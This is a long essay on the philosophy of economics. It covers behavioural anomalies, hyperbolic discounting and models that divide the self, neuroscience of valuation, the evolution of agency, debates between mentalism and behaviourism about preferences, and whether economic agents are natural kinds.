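The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman produced famous examples of the first two. They described a politically active woman called Linda, and most people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In another experiment, they asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When they told one group that the first response would save 200 for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When they told another group that 400 would die under the same response, only 22% chose it.

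Experimenters often study concern for others with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People frequently reject small shares, though a purely selfish player would take any amount. This is less of a problem for the theory than the other findings, because someone who dislikes unfair offers can still have consistent preferences. Ross says few economists assume narrow selfishness unless the setting gives them a reason to. But if people pick up preferences from those around them, their choices may not stay consistent over time.

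These findings changed economics. Ross quotes Rubinstein's 2007 remark that papers that included present bias had been difficult to publish in leading journals ten years earlier, and that papers that ignored it had since become almost impossible to publish there.

Ross accepts the findings but doesn't think they refute a theory of markets. He also objects that experimenters model their subjects as if they had no past and no reputation, then treat any departure from the model's prediction as an error. He notes that experimenters can, with deliberate effort, get people to act much more like economic agents. Behavioural economists could fairly reply that a theory of choice ought to cover people who haven't had such treatment.

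### Preferring 100, then 50

The findings about time do most to divide the person into parts. Psychologists often describe how people value delayed rewards by

value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

where a larger k means greater impatience. They call this hyperbolic discounting. Suppose someone has a k of 1 per day, which is extremely impatient, and can have either 50 or, three days later, 100.

| When the 50 is due | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
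|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 25 |
| In 2 days | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| In 10 days | 4.5 | 7.1 |

With ten days to go, this person prefers the 100. Two days before the 50 is due they are indifferent, and after that they prefer the 50. They have learned nothing, and both payments are still due on the same dates. No single ranking of the two payments fits both choices. A trader could profit by charging a small fee to swap the 50 for the 100 in advance, and another to swap it back on the day the 50 is due.

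Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which each extra day reduces value by the same proportion. If value halves every day, 100 in three days is worth 12.5 today, so 50 today is worth four times as much. Delaying both rewards by ten more days divides both values by 1,024, so the 50 is still worth four times as much. An exponential discounter can be just as impatient, but delaying both rewards equally never changes which one they prefer.

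A person's k varies with what they are discounting. Ross reports that most people discount money less steeply than they discount particular things they want to consume. They don't seem to discount petrol or computer paper hyperbolically. Gambling addicts discount the future steeply, like other addicts, but are unusually tolerant of risk. This variety makes it hard to treat k as a fixed property of an organism.

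### Three ways to divide a person

One response to such reversals is to look for consistent agents inside the person. In the simplest version, two brain systems each discount exponentially, one steeply and the other gently. Suppose the impatient system keeps only a tenth of a reward's value for each day of delay, the patient system keeps 95%, and the person acts on the average of the two. If the 50 is available today, it is worth 50 to both systems. The 100 in three days is worth 0.1 to the impatient system and 85.7 to the patient one, an average of 42.9, so the person takes the 50. If both payments are delayed by ten more days, the averages are about 15 for the 50 and 25.7 for the 100, so the person prefers the 100. The impatient system still favours the 50, but both payments are now worth too little to it to affect the average. Ann and Bob's household was inconsistent for a similar reason.

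Another approach divides the person over time. In models by Drazen Prelec and Ronit Bodner, and by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, a series of selves take turns controlling the whole body. Each has somewhat different preferences and imperfect knowledge of the others. A self who refuses a cigarette today gives later selves evidence that they will hold out too, which makes refusing worthwhile even though one cigarette does little harm. Both willpower and giving in can therefore be equilibria of a game between the selves.

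The psychiatrist George Ainslie divides the person into interests instead. In a smoker who is trying to quit, a short-range interest in smoking competes with a long-range interest in stopping. Visiting a bar, where lapses are likely, helps the interest in smoking, while planning to go jogging helps the interest in stopping. Ainslie identifies an interest by its object, so it lasts only as long as the behaviour it motivates remains possible. An interest in surfing the web to avoid a tax return disappears when the return is finished. Most itches have no outside cause and fade if briefly ignored, and Ross says the interest in scratching these is the itch itself. So nobody could find an interest by looking for a particular piece of brain tissue.

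The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer keep a single agent and treat temptation as something its own body inflicts on it. Their agent ranks whole menus of options:

value of a menu = highest (u + v) on the menu − highest v on the menu

In this model, u measures how good an option is by the agent's considered judgement, and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose a salad has a u of 10 and a v of 0, while a burger has a u of 4 and a v of 5. A menu with only salad is worth 10. If the restaurant adds burgers, the agent still orders salad, because its u and v sum to 10 and the burger's sum to 9, but resisting the burger reduces the menu's value by 5, to 5. If the burger's v is 8 instead, its sum is 12, so the agent orders it and the menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4. In both cases the agent is better off without the burger on the menu, so it may avoid the restaurant that serves burgers without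 being inconsistent.

Ross says that models of this kind fit the data well, but partly because they are flexible, since the modeller decides what counts as a temptation. He asks why an urge to put too much butter on toast should count as an outside disturbance when a longing for a sports car counts as one of the person's preferences. The only reason for this division is that it lets economists keep using standard consumer theory. Ross thinks that reason is respectable, and says Gul and Pesendorfer agree, but it can't establish where the real agent is.

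### Two discounting systems or one?

The theory of two brain systems is easier to test. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned the brains of students as they chose between a smaller gift certificate sooner and a larger one later. Sometimes the smaller one was available the same day, and sometimes both required a wait of at least two weeks. Several regions that receive dopamine, including the ventral striatum, were more active when a same-day reward was available. Regions at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and were more active relative to the dopamine regions when students chose to wait. McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system and a patient system compete to control the choice.

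Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this in 2007 by offering people $20 immediately or a larger sum after a delay of a few hours to six months. Because the immediate offer never changed, differences in brain activity from one choice to the next had to come from the delayed offer. They estimated each person's k from the choices and used it to calculate what each delayed offer was worth to that person. Activity in the ventral striatum and other supposedly impatient regions rose and fell with this value. It did not fall off with delay faster than the person's own valuations did, as it should have if these regions had been the impatient system.

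This result also suggests another explanation for what McClure and colleagues saw. People value a reward more if they can have it today, so a region that tracks value will be more active when a reward is immediate, even if that region discounts delayed rewards no more than the rest of the brain does.

Later work has mostly supported a single scale of value. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett 2018) describes a 2012 survey by Dino Levy and Glimcher of experiments on human choice. Activity in the ventral striatum increased with the value of monetary rewards, including uncertain and delayed ones, and the survey found consistent results for food, drink, pain and reputation. Other regions may still affect self-control. When Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left side of the prefrontal cortex in a 2010 study, people chose immediate rewards more often but rated the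 rewards just as before. So brain processes can have opposing effects on a choice, but the evidence is against two systems with separate discount rates.

Ross takes this as a warning against expecting every useful division of a person to match a part of the brain. Ainslie's interests describe how a whole person behaves in particular surroundings, and people can behave as if they had many discount rates even if their brains calculate with one. Ross is more hopeful about treating a group of neurons as economists treat a firm, by asking what it would do if it optimised consistently, without claiming to describe how it works inside. He cites a 2008 model of the dopamine system by Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean as a first example. In such a model, dopamine neurons increase their utility by suppressing competing circuits. If they succeed too well, the person becomes addicted, so what is best for the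 modelled agent can be disastrous for the person.

In his 2005 book Ross went further and held that the parts are agents while the whole person is not. Davis (2007), in *Review of Economic Theory and Cognitive Science by Don Ross*, finds this unproven. He argues that calling the parts agents because they have utility functions begs the question, since Ross defines agents as things that have utility functions. Brain functions can also move from one area to another, often changing as they do, so it is unclear what counts as one module. Ross argues that social life keeps people from having stable preferences, and Davis asks why interaction inside the person doesn't do the same to the parts. He also sees no reason why a human being can't be an agent despite internal conflict if a country can.

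Ross's 2012 definition avoids some of this, because it lets a modeller attach a utility function to anything if doing so helps with prediction and explanation. But that includes whole people, so the definition gives Ross no general reason to prefer parts of brains to people as agents. He can only appeal to the success of particular models, and in 2012 he thought it was too early to say much about those.

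### Did evolution make agents?

Biologists also treat organisms as agents, a practice the philosopher Samir Okasha calls agential thinking in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). A biologist treats an evolved organism, even a plant, as if it were pursuing a goal such as survival, and treats its traits as strategies for achieving that goal. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses Okasha's example of a cactus, whose spines are its strategy against animals that would eat it, and emphasises that he means this in an extended or metaphorical sense.

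Okasha separates several meanings of "agent". In the most demanding sense, an agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions, which rules out most organisms. In a much weaker sense, used in AI, even a thermostat is an agent because it senses its surroundings and responds to them. The economist's sense requires only consistent choices, and researchers have tested whether rats, pigeons and insects make them.

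Natural selection could make organisms consistent. An animal that kept travelling in a circle between three feeding sites would waste energy and probably leave fewer offspring than one that settled at the best site. The biologist Alan Grafen has argued mathematically that, under many conditions, selection leads organisms to behave as if they were maximising a measure of reproductive success. Organisms would then resemble agents for an underlying reason, as natural kinds require. But biologists can apply similar reasoning to genes and to some groups, so it doesn't show that organisms in particular are the agents. Consumers also don't maximise reproductive success, since many of them buy contraceptives.

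The philosopher David Spurrett argues that an animal can make better trade-offs if its brain values the available actions on a common scale. An animal may be thirsty, hungry and close to a predator all at once, and its possible actions have different benefits and drawbacks. A fixed order of priorities would be simple, but an animal that always drank before eating would give up any amount of food for a sip of water. Spurrett calls the values on the common scale preferences, and says they need not be conscious. He expects them to evolve when the gains from choosing better outweigh the resources needed for the machinery.

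Spurrett's argument in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* also suggests why choices should belong to the whole organism. He imagines an animal with a separate body part for every task, like a Swiss Army knife. It would be enormous, and most of its parts would be idle most of the time. Real animals use the same limbs for many tasks, so a dog can't walk and scratch at the same time, and its nervous system has to select one action before sending signals to the muscles. Experimenters have found signs of values at about this stage. Michael Platt and Glimcher gave monkeys juice for looking at one target or another. Before a monkey moved its eyes, activity in the neurons for each movement varied with the juice the monkey could expect from that movement.

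I find this a better biological argument for one agent per organism than the general appeal to natural selection, because the many processes that can compete inside an animal have to share one set of limbs.

It doesn't produce a textbook agent, though. Representing values accurately takes a lot of resources, and Spurrett expects brains to take shortcuts. Nerve cells tend to encode quantities relative to a shifting baseline, which may compress long delays. A three-day wait may then seem long if it starts today but short if it starts in ten days, which would produce a reversal like the one with 50 and 100. Adding a poor option can also reduce the difference that the brain registers between two good ones. Some behaviour doesn't depend on values at all. A sea slug that eats almost any animal matter doesn't eat its own eggs while laying them because a hormone stops its mouth from moving, so it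 doesn't need to rank eggs below other food.

So evolution may well have produced a real category of animals that compare their options on a common scale. But this category differs from that of economic agents, because it leaves out firms and countries and includes animals whose choices don't fit any utility function.

### How people become agent-like

Economic models sometimes predict what people do, even though people are so inconsistent. Ross argues that institutions help make people consistent enough for this, as does the social pressure that turns human organisms into distinct persons. He thinks an insect is closer to being an economic agent than a human being is, because its behaviour is more fixed.

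Ross starts with how hard it is for people to coordinate. Language lets humans plan an almost unlimited range of joint projects, and every action can affect many people who may respond to it. Ross imagines a colleague suggesting that they nominate someone for a committee. To find the best reply, he would have to work out how everyone affected might react, how others might react to them, and so on. He would also have to predict his own behaviour, even though he can't observe much of what happens in his brain. People often coordinate smoothly even though nobody can solve this problem.

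According to Ross, they make it manageable by requiring one another to be predictable. People expect others to tell understandable stories about themselves and to act accordingly. Parents enforce this first, and then other children do. Punishments such as a frown or a refusal to talk take almost no effort to impose, but humans are sensitive enough for them to work. Someone who has a reputation as a careful saver, and who thinks of herself as one, can do fewer things without having to explain herself. *Economics is converging with sociology but not with psychology* (Ross, 2022) describes minds themselves as structures that people shape in one another through such expectations.

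Institutions do more to make people behave like prudent economic agents. Ross says most of his readers will save enough for a fairly comfortable retirement, although in an unfamiliar setting they would discount hyperbolically and keep changing their minds. If they overspend, their credit ratings fall. If that doesn't stop them, the bank may step in, and if enough people overspend, the central bank may raise interest rates. Ross wrote this in mid-2007 and suggested that market institutions were already correcting the imprudence of the housing bubble. The correction came as a financial crisis, so institutions can let people behave imprudently for years and then impose the consequences all at once.

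This reply makes a person's consistency depend on the setting, which is a large concession. Ross admits that the same reader who struggles to save may visit a casino. A utility function that fits someone's pension contributions may therefore fail to predict their bets at roulette. Economists need psychology or sociology to know where a model will stop working, and Ross accepts that studying the human organism is sometimes crucial, especially for applying the theory to small groups.

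Ross also gives up the idea that people come to a market or a game with fixed preferences. He told Marshall, in *Economics, Metaphysics and Cognition*, that this is a useful idealisation for many purposes, but an extreme one and therefore false. He replaces it with conditional game theory, Wynn Stirling's method, in which players' preferences can depend on one another's. On Ross's account, people who adjust their norms come to approximate different agents, so one human life may contain a sequence of them. Davis's question about what holds an individual together therefore remains, and the two men's answers are closer than their dispute suggests. Davis looks for the unity of a person in the ability to move between social roles, while Ross looks for it in the effort to keep a single story going among other people.

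Ross's answer also implies that something outside the model makes people resemble economic agents. If credit ratings and disapproving neighbours make people more consistent, they do so whether or not an economist is modelling those people.

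## Are preferences inner states or summaries of choice?

Credit ratings and disapproving neighbours may make a person's choices more consistent, but we can't tell from that what has changed inside the person, or whether anything inside matters. Behaviourists about preferences think nothing inside matters, because they take a preference to be just a pattern in what someone chooses. Mentalists think a preference is a psychological state that causes the choices. On a third view, a preference is a disposition, like solubility, that may rest on a psychological state in one case and on a voting rule in another.

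Suppose a greengrocer keeps a bowl of free apples by the door. A shopper takes an apple when there are two in the bowl, but not when there is only one. Like Sen's polite guest, she violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, yet her behaviour is easy to understand.

An economist can make her choices consistent by describing her options in more detail. She then ranks taking an apple and leaving one behind above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it fits all her choices. All three camps can accept the ranking, but they disagree about what it describes.

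### Three accounts of the shopper

Behaviourists hold that the ranking describes only the shopper's choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who built the model of temptation with salads and burgers, defended this position in 2008 as "mindless economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, identify three claims in that defence: only evidence about choices should count for or against an economic theory, theories that predict the same choices are the same theory, and a theory should represent choices as maximising something. Suppose one economist thinks the shopper has good manners and another thinks she is afraid of looking greedy. On this view, the two economists have the same theory of her if no choice she could make would distinguish their explanations.

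Economists have practical reasons to like behaviourism. Most of their data are records of what people bought, so treating preferences as patterns of choice means they don't have to infer mental states. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, also sees advantages in treating the decision process as a black box, since economists can then leave psychology to psychologists, avoid committing to any one account of how people decide, and apply the same theory to decision-makers that work in different ways.

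Dietrich and List reply that behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise use only choices as evidence and still think they are evidence of something else. The phrase "revealed preference" even suggests this, since a choice can't reveal a preference if the two are the same thing.

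Mentalists think the shopper's ranking describes a state of her mind. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls a preference a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks one option against another, and subjective because it ranks them as she understands them. It is total because it includes everything that matters to her choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. Her manners are therefore part of the ranking, so although she likes apples, she prefers, all things considered, to leave the last one.

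Dietrich and List argue for mentalism from the way scientists treat things they can't see. Physicists believe in electrons, although they observe only effects such as the trails of droplets in a cloud chamber, because their best theories need electrons. The argument has three premises:

- Our best theories of economic decisions can't do without relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
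- In a normal science, we should provisionally accept that whatever our best theories need is real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
- Economics is a normal science.

So we should provisionally accept preferences as real. Dietrich and List add that they are mental, because preferences motivate an agent's actions, and anything that plays this role is probably a mental state. They don't claim that a textbook ranking describes preferences accurately, since a physicist's model of a planet also leaves out nearly everything about the planet. They also don't expect to find the ranking in a particular part of the brain. We can predict that a cat will go to whichever room smells of food without knowing anything about its neurons.

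This argument may prove more than most mentalists want. The gravity model of trade is a successful theory, and in Feenstra's derivation the agents are countries. By the same reasoning, we should accept that countries have preferences and take this as a sign that they have minds. List, with Philip Pettit, has defended a similar view of organised groups, but others may prefer to reject a premise. The second premise is the obvious candidate, since an economist can find it useful to treat a country as one agent without believing that it is one.

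In *Preferences*, the philosopher Guala treats preferences as real but not all mental. Calling salt soluble means that it has properties that make it dissolve when put in water. People knew salt was soluble long before chemists could explain why. In the same way, the shopper has properties that make her leave an apple when she believes it is the last. She may do this one day because she feels a twinge of embarrassment, another day because she thinks about the next customer, and after a year from habit. An economist can attribute the same preference to her throughout, because her disposition stays the same even though the mechanism behind it changes.

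Mechanisms vary even more between people and organisations. A tired car buyer who just counts which car is better on more features can end up with circular preferences, and so can a hiring committee, for the same reason as the board of three directors. Guala, whose slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans", points out that these problems need different remedies. Presenting the cars differently might help the buyer, but the committee needs a new voting rule, and facts about its members' minds don't explain the circle unless the current rule is included.

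Guala and the mentalists disagree less than they seem to. Dietrich and List also define mental states largely by what they do, and allow that different physical processes can play the same role. Guala replies that nobody would have fought over mentalism if it meant only this. Behavioural economists wanted their colleagues to study how people actually decide, and have used psychology to explain features of human preferences, such as why losses weigh more than gains of the same size. On Guala's reading, the preferences in such theories are still dispositions. The remaining disagreement is about whether one science could explain the preferences of people, crabs, committees and robots. Guala doubts it, and Dietrich and List's argument doesn't show that one could.

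### Finding out why she leaves it

The shopper might leave the last apple out of courtesy to the next customer, or because she doesn't want people to think her greedy. She might also suspect that everyone else has rejected it. All three explanations fit what we have seen so far, but they predict different behaviour in new situations:

| Why she leaves the last apple | Nobody can see her | An assistant whispers that more apples are coming | An assistant assures her that the apple is good |
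|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | Leaves it | Takes it | Leaves it |
| Fear of looking greedy | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Suspicion | Leaves it | Leaves it | Takes it |

A behaviourist can use all the evidence in this table, because it consists of further choices. A mentalist would also ask her. Dietrich and List discuss a similar guest who avoids the largest apple. They say that the rival explanations differ in the reports we would expect from an honest person and in how well they fit our explanations of other behaviour. They would also accept physiological evidence if it helped. Guala can use any of this evidence to study what underlies the disposition, but he needs to know only what she does under various conditions and beliefs to establish that she has it.

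Those conditions should include costs. We should find out what it would take for her to accept the last apple, because for Guala, preferences explain behaviour that responds to costs and benefits. If she takes it when she has missed lunch, or when the greengrocer offers her a small discount, she is weighing courtesy against other things. If nothing could ever make her take it, her behaviour falls outside the theory of choice and is more like that of the sea slug that can't eat its own eggs while laying them.

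The table also shows why it matters how we read a ranking that fits the data so far. If we had seen the shopper only on days when the bowl was full, "she prefers an apple to nothing" would have summarised her choices perfectly. As a claim about what she is disposed to do, or about what goes on in her mind, it would have been false. Most economists use preferences to predict unobserved choices, so a summary of past choices isn't enough. A behaviourist who wants to make predictions has to include choices the shopper would make as well as those she has made, and that position is already close to Guala's.

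### Choices don't separate preferences from beliefs

The suspicious shopper has ordinary preferences, since she wants good apples, not bad ones. She behaves like the courteous shopper because she believes something different. Guala gives a similar case with two pizzerias. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but thinks it is closed, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent makes the same choice even though his preference is the opposite of Tony's, because he prefers Bella Napoli.

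More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose a courteous shopper values the last apple at 1, but counts it as a loss of 3 if another customer then goes without, which she thinks has a 50% chance of happening. Taking the apple is worth 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 to her, so she leaves it. A second shopper counts depriving someone as a loss of 10 but thinks the chance is only 15%, so taking the apple is worth 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.5 to her too. If the greengrocer offered them money to take it, they would both give in at the same price. Only the probability multiplied by the loss affects their choices, so no offer of this sort can show how much of their reluctance comes from belief and how much from preference.

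The greengrocer could try to measure a shopper's belief separately by selling her a bet that pays a pound if another customer comes looking for an apple. If she would pay up to 50p, she apparently thinks the chance is 50%. But this works only if a pound is worth as much to her whether or not the customer turns up, which is an assumption about her preferences. Guala describes behaviourists as trapped in a circle, because they can infer preferences from choices if they know the beliefs, or beliefs if they know the preferences, but they can't infer both from choices alone.

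Samuelson could ignore this problem because his consumers knew exactly what they were buying. Game theorists have to address it because what a player should do depends on what the others will do. Hausman also objects that games require preferences between outcomes that a player never gets to choose between. The shopper may prefer the next customer eating the apple to the greengrocer throwing it away, but she can't choose between these outcomes once she has left the shop. A behaviourist can reply that she would save the apple if she could, but this again replaces a record of choices with a disposition.

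Thoma concedes that economists must refer to an agent's beliefs, but only to describe the agent's options, and calls this a limited mentalism. The description must be consistent with what the agent believes about her options and include any feature she perceives that affects her choice. If the bowl holds two apples but one is hidden under a napkin, the shopper's option is "taking the last apple", because that is what she thinks she would be doing. Her preference can still be a pattern in her choices among options described this way.

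Critics reply that Thoma's account still relies on preferences, under another name. The shopper believes, among other things, that the apple is the last one and that the bowl is blue. Under Thoma's rule, the description includes the first but not the second, presumably because the shopper cares about leaving an apple for others and doesn't care about the colour of bowls. A list of the features that affect her choices would then be a list of what matters to her.

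But an economist can compile the list without knowing why anything is on it. The economist need only swap the blue bowl for a white one and see whether the shopper behaves differently. So the critics seem right that Thoma's rule relies on information about what affects her choices, though not that it requires a theory of her mind.

A bigger danger is that the rule could make everyone consistent. The buyer whose choices among the apple, the pear and the fig go in a circle is clearly affected by which other fruit is on offer. If we add that to the description, an apple offered with a pear becomes a different option from an apple offered with a fig, and the circle disappears. Economists therefore need some reason to count "the last in the bowl" as a real difference between options but not "offered with a fig". A mentalist can appeal to what people care about, while a behaviourist could require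 the feature to affect other choices in a similar way, for example by checking whether the shopper also leaves the last biscuit.

Thoma also argues against mentalism, with the example of someone who usually drinks coffee for its taste but drinks tea before an important meeting to keep calm. To fit both choices into one ranking, we need options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting". Thoma doubts that people form preferences this detailed. On ordinary days the coffee drinker just thinks about the taste, and our shopper probably doesn't think about the last apple while the bowl is full.

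This is a good objection to anyone who thinks preferences are conscious judgements. It is weaker against mentalists who define a preference by what it does, because they can identify it with the whole mechanism that makes the shopper respond to the number of apples, including the parts that are idle when the bowl is full. Thoma replies that the word "preference" then adds nothing to the explanation. That is nearly true for a single choice, but over many choices the ranking rules out any mechanism that would produce only some of them, such as one that makes the shopper grab every apple she sees.

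### Can a pattern explain a choice?

Suppose the greengrocer asks why the shopper left the apple, and an economist answers that she prefers to leave last apples. If this means only that she leaves them, the answer just repeats what the greengrocer wanted explained. The economist Ken Binmore accepts this consequence. In his example, we say that Pandora prefers *b* to *a* because she chooses *b*, and her preference isn't the reason for her choice. On this view, economists can use preferences to predict choices but not to explain them.

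The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has offered behaviourists two defences. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020), she rejects the assumption about explanation behind the objection and recommends a unificationist account, on which we explain things by showing that many of them follow from a few patterns. The shopper's preference would then help to explain why she left the apple by connecting that choice with her choices about the last biscuit and the last seat on the bus.

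In *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, Vredenburgh (2023) goes further and argues that behavioural preferences can be causes. Vredenburgh defines such a preference as a simple rule that leads to the same choice in the same type of context, and takes the main example from the economist Thomas Schelling. In 1971 Schelling modelled a town as a grid of squares with two groups of residents. Residents stay if a large enough share of their neighbours belong to their own group, and otherwise move to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. With a threshold of 40%, someone with eight neighbours stays if four belong to their own group and moves if only three do. When the groups are about the same size, the town becomes segregated if the threshold is above a third but not if it is below, so residents who would be content to live in a minority can produce segregation.

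Some residents may be racists, while others may like a mixed neighbourhood as long as they aren't too isolated. If they all move under the same conditions, their reasons don't affect the pattern. Changing the threshold does change the pattern, and Vredenburgh counts something as a cause if changing it would change the result. The rule also gives a more general explanation than any single motive would, because it covers residents with many different motives.

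Suppose a greengrocer puts out twenty apples and a hundred customers follow our shopper's rule of never taking the last one. One apple will be left at closing time, or two if the rule is to leave the last two. The rule explains what is left in the bowl, whether the customers were courteous or suspicious. But if the greengrocer puts up a sign saying that more apples are coming, the courteous customers will take the last one and the suspicious customers won't. The rule works as an explanation only while nothing changes the reasons behind it, and economists often want to know what will happen when something does.

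Vredenburgh accepts that psychology usually explains a particular person's choice better. Vredenburgh intends the defence for large-scale patterns, and for two situations in which much of the explanation lies outside the agent's mind. In the first, researchers can't cleanly separate the agent from its surroundings, as in some models of financial markets, where prices carry information that no trader has to hold in mind. In the second, the surroundings leave the agent little choice. Herbert Simon pointed out that an ant's path across a beach is complicated because the beach is. Similarly, a firm may pursue profit because its creditors and rivals would otherwise ruin it.

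Critics of this revival of revealed preference ask what it would mean to change one choice and nothing else. Suppose someone slips the last apple into the shopper's bag on Monday without her noticing. She goes home with it, but on Tuesday she will leave the last apple as usual. To change what she does on Tuesday, we would have to change whatever lies behind her behaviour on both days. So her choices share an underlying cause, and don't cause one another in the way a causal reading of preferences would require.

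This seems decisive against anyone who identifies a preference with a set of actual choices. It is weaker against Vredenburgh, who identifies a preference with a disposition. But then it is hard to say how a behavioural preference differs from a mental state defined by what it does. Vredenburgh answers that under such definitions too many things would have minds, and that a disposition that depends partly on creditors and rivals isn't a fact about anyone's psychology. Guala could agree with both points, so the most defensible form of behaviourism is very close to the dispositional view.

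### Several disputes in one

Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, suggests why the positions keep running together. The question of whether economists should study the psychology behind choices hides at least five others. For the shopper, they are roughly these:

- Do economists care which parts of her brain are involved?
- Do they care what causes her preferences and what else those preferences cause, such as a blush when someone catches her with the last apple?
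- How much must an inner state do before it counts as a genuine variable?
- Do they care whether her preferences could have been different?
- When they talk about her choices, do they mean what she does intentionally or just what her body does?

The last question matters because people often act in ignorance. If someone's sleeve sweeps the last apple into her bag, her body has taken it without her choosing it. Hausman objects that if we count such movements as choices, economists' models are nearly always false. Clarke replies that a behaviourist can count only intentional choices. Clarke, Thoma and Vredenburgh all accept intentions in the description of a choice, which is a mentalist view, but deny that economists need to study the brain, which is a behaviourist one.

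The question about genuine variables is a problem for mentalists. Suppose we define the shopper's courtesy as whatever inner condition results from seeing a single apple and makes her leave it. Something in her must connect the sight with the action, so anyone who leaves single apples has courtesy in this sense. To claim that courtesy causes her behaviour is then only to claim that she leaves single apples.

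To say more, a mentalist has to restrict what counts as a genuine inner variable. One restriction is that the variable must occupy a particular region of the brain, but Dietrich and List want to avoid such commitments. Another is that it must be possible to change the variable. Clarke argues that this would commit mentalists to the claim that, for any ranking at all, some intervention could give a consumer that ranking, even one that puts 100 apples above 2, 2 above 3, 3 above none, none above 1, and 1 above 99. Clarke finds it hard to believe that people are so malleable. But the interventions need only be possible in principle, and a mentalist might reply that enough rewiring of a brain could produce almost any behaviour.

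A better solution may be to use the variable to explain more than one thing. If the same state makes the shopper leave the apple, give up her seat and blush when she forgets her manners, then a drug or an argument that weakened it should affect all three. We would not expect this if each had a separate mechanism. Clarke suspects that variables that appear at several steps of a theory will cause difficulties for the argument. Using the variable this way would give mentalism real content, but also make it easier to refute.

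### What a candidate for preferences needs

On a strict behaviourist view, anything has preferences if its choices fit a ranking under some reasonable description of the options. Even Becker's random consumer has preferences in this sense if we look only at its average purchases. It has none on the dispositional view, because nothing about the consumer favours one affordable basket over another.

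A disposition must extend to choices that nobody has observed, and it must respond to an option's drawbacks, such as pain, effort or price. Hermit crabs have such dispositions. In experiments, crabs given electric shocks were more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. Mice follow a well-defined demand curve when they have to work for different kinds of water. The program that buys the first plane ticket to score at least 70 also qualifies if the price affects the score, since it will generally stop buying a flight that becomes too expensive. Experimenters can test for such dispositions by varying the offers and recording the choices, as researchers now do with AI systems.

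Mentalists also require an inner cause of the right sort. The ticket program has inner causes, since changing the 70 in its code to a 90 would change what it buys. But it scores each flight separately and never compares two of them, so it doesn't seem to make the comparative evaluations that Hausman has in mind. Dietrich and List might still say it has preferences, since they look for whatever plays the role of motivating the purchase. A second program might store a full ranking of flights and always buy the same tickets as the first. A behaviourist would attribute the same preferences to both programs, and so would Guala if the programs responded alike to every change in the offers. A mentalist would have to read the code to decide whether their preferences were the same.

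## Can a constructed agent also be a natural kind?

The two ticket programs always buy the same flights but have little in common inside. A chemist who found a difference like that between two samples of copper would conclude that one of them wasn't copper, but an economist would give both programs the same utility function. If economic agents can differ this much, it is unclear why anything we learn about one should hold for another.

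John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that white things share little besides whiteness, whereas samples of phosphorus share properties that chemists could go on discovering indefinitely. In *The Plurality of Economic Classifications*, Frasser and Guzmán-Castro (2024) see Mill as a distant forerunner of the philosophers who judge economics by whether its categories are natural kinds. These philosophers have used several standards, and the economic agent meets some much better than others.

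### Exceptionless laws

Alexander Rosenberg at first believed that microeconomics could discover laws like those of the natural sciences, but later changed his mind and tried to explain why it hadn't found any. He took a natural kind to be a class of things that are alike in their causes and effects. Economists explain choices by what people believe and prefer, so they could find laws of choice only if beliefs and preferences were natural kinds. Rosenberg argued that they aren't, writing in 1992 that beliefs and desires "do not divide nature at the joints." A wish for apples may lead one person to buy some, another to plant a tree and a third to wait until payday, depending on what else each person wants and believes.

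Rosenberg thought this explained why economists' predictions had not improved. An astronomer can predict a planet's path better by measuring its position more precisely. To improve a prediction in the same way, an economist would have to measure more precisely how strongly someone wants or believes something. Rosenberg saw no way to do that without relying on the person's other beliefs and preferences and assuming that the person maximises utility.

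Alan Nelson made a parallel argument in 1990 about commodities, the goods and services that have prices in general equilibrium theory. He didn't object to "commodity" beginning as an everyday concept, because Newton had successfully refined another one, "body". His objection was that commodities exist only in societies with certain systems of property, production and exchange, unlike bodies, which people encounter everywhere. He concluded that economics was bound to fail because "the things that it is supposed to be dealing with are not there".

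Harold Kincaid replied in 1995 that Rosenberg and Nelson were demanding a universality that respectable sciences lack. Geologists and ecologists, for example, study arrangements that may be peculiar to one planet. Anyone can also make a claim universal in form by replacing the name of a place with a general description of it. Some philosophers also deny that a good explanation needs a law.

The economic agent fails the test of exceptionless laws. An agent takes the highest-ranked option available by definition, so this is not a discovered law. Even the law of demand has exceptions among consistent consumers, since a very poor family may buy more bread when the price of bread rises because it can no longer afford meat. But biologists have no exceptionless laws about robins either, and what they learn from some robins usually holds for others. Failing this test is therefore only weak evidence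 that the agent is not a natural kind. Rosenberg's complaint about measurement is harder to dismiss, because it would still apply if economists wanted only rough generalisations.

### Essences and minds

An essence is a property that all members of a kind share and that explains their other properties, as copper's atomic structure explains why it conducts electricity. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson hopes that definitions based on essential properties will spare economists many disputes about words, and suggests that the lack of a shared definition of the firm may have slowed research on it.

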